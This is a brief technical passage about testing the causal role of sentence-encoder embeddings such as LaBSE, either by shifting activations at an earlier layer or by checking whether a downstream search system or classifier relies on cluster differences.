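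The embedding is the final output of a sentence encoder such as LaBSE, so nothing inside the model uses it afterwards. The test then has to either shift the activations at an earlier layer or check whether the search system or classifier that receives the embedding relies on the difference between clusters.
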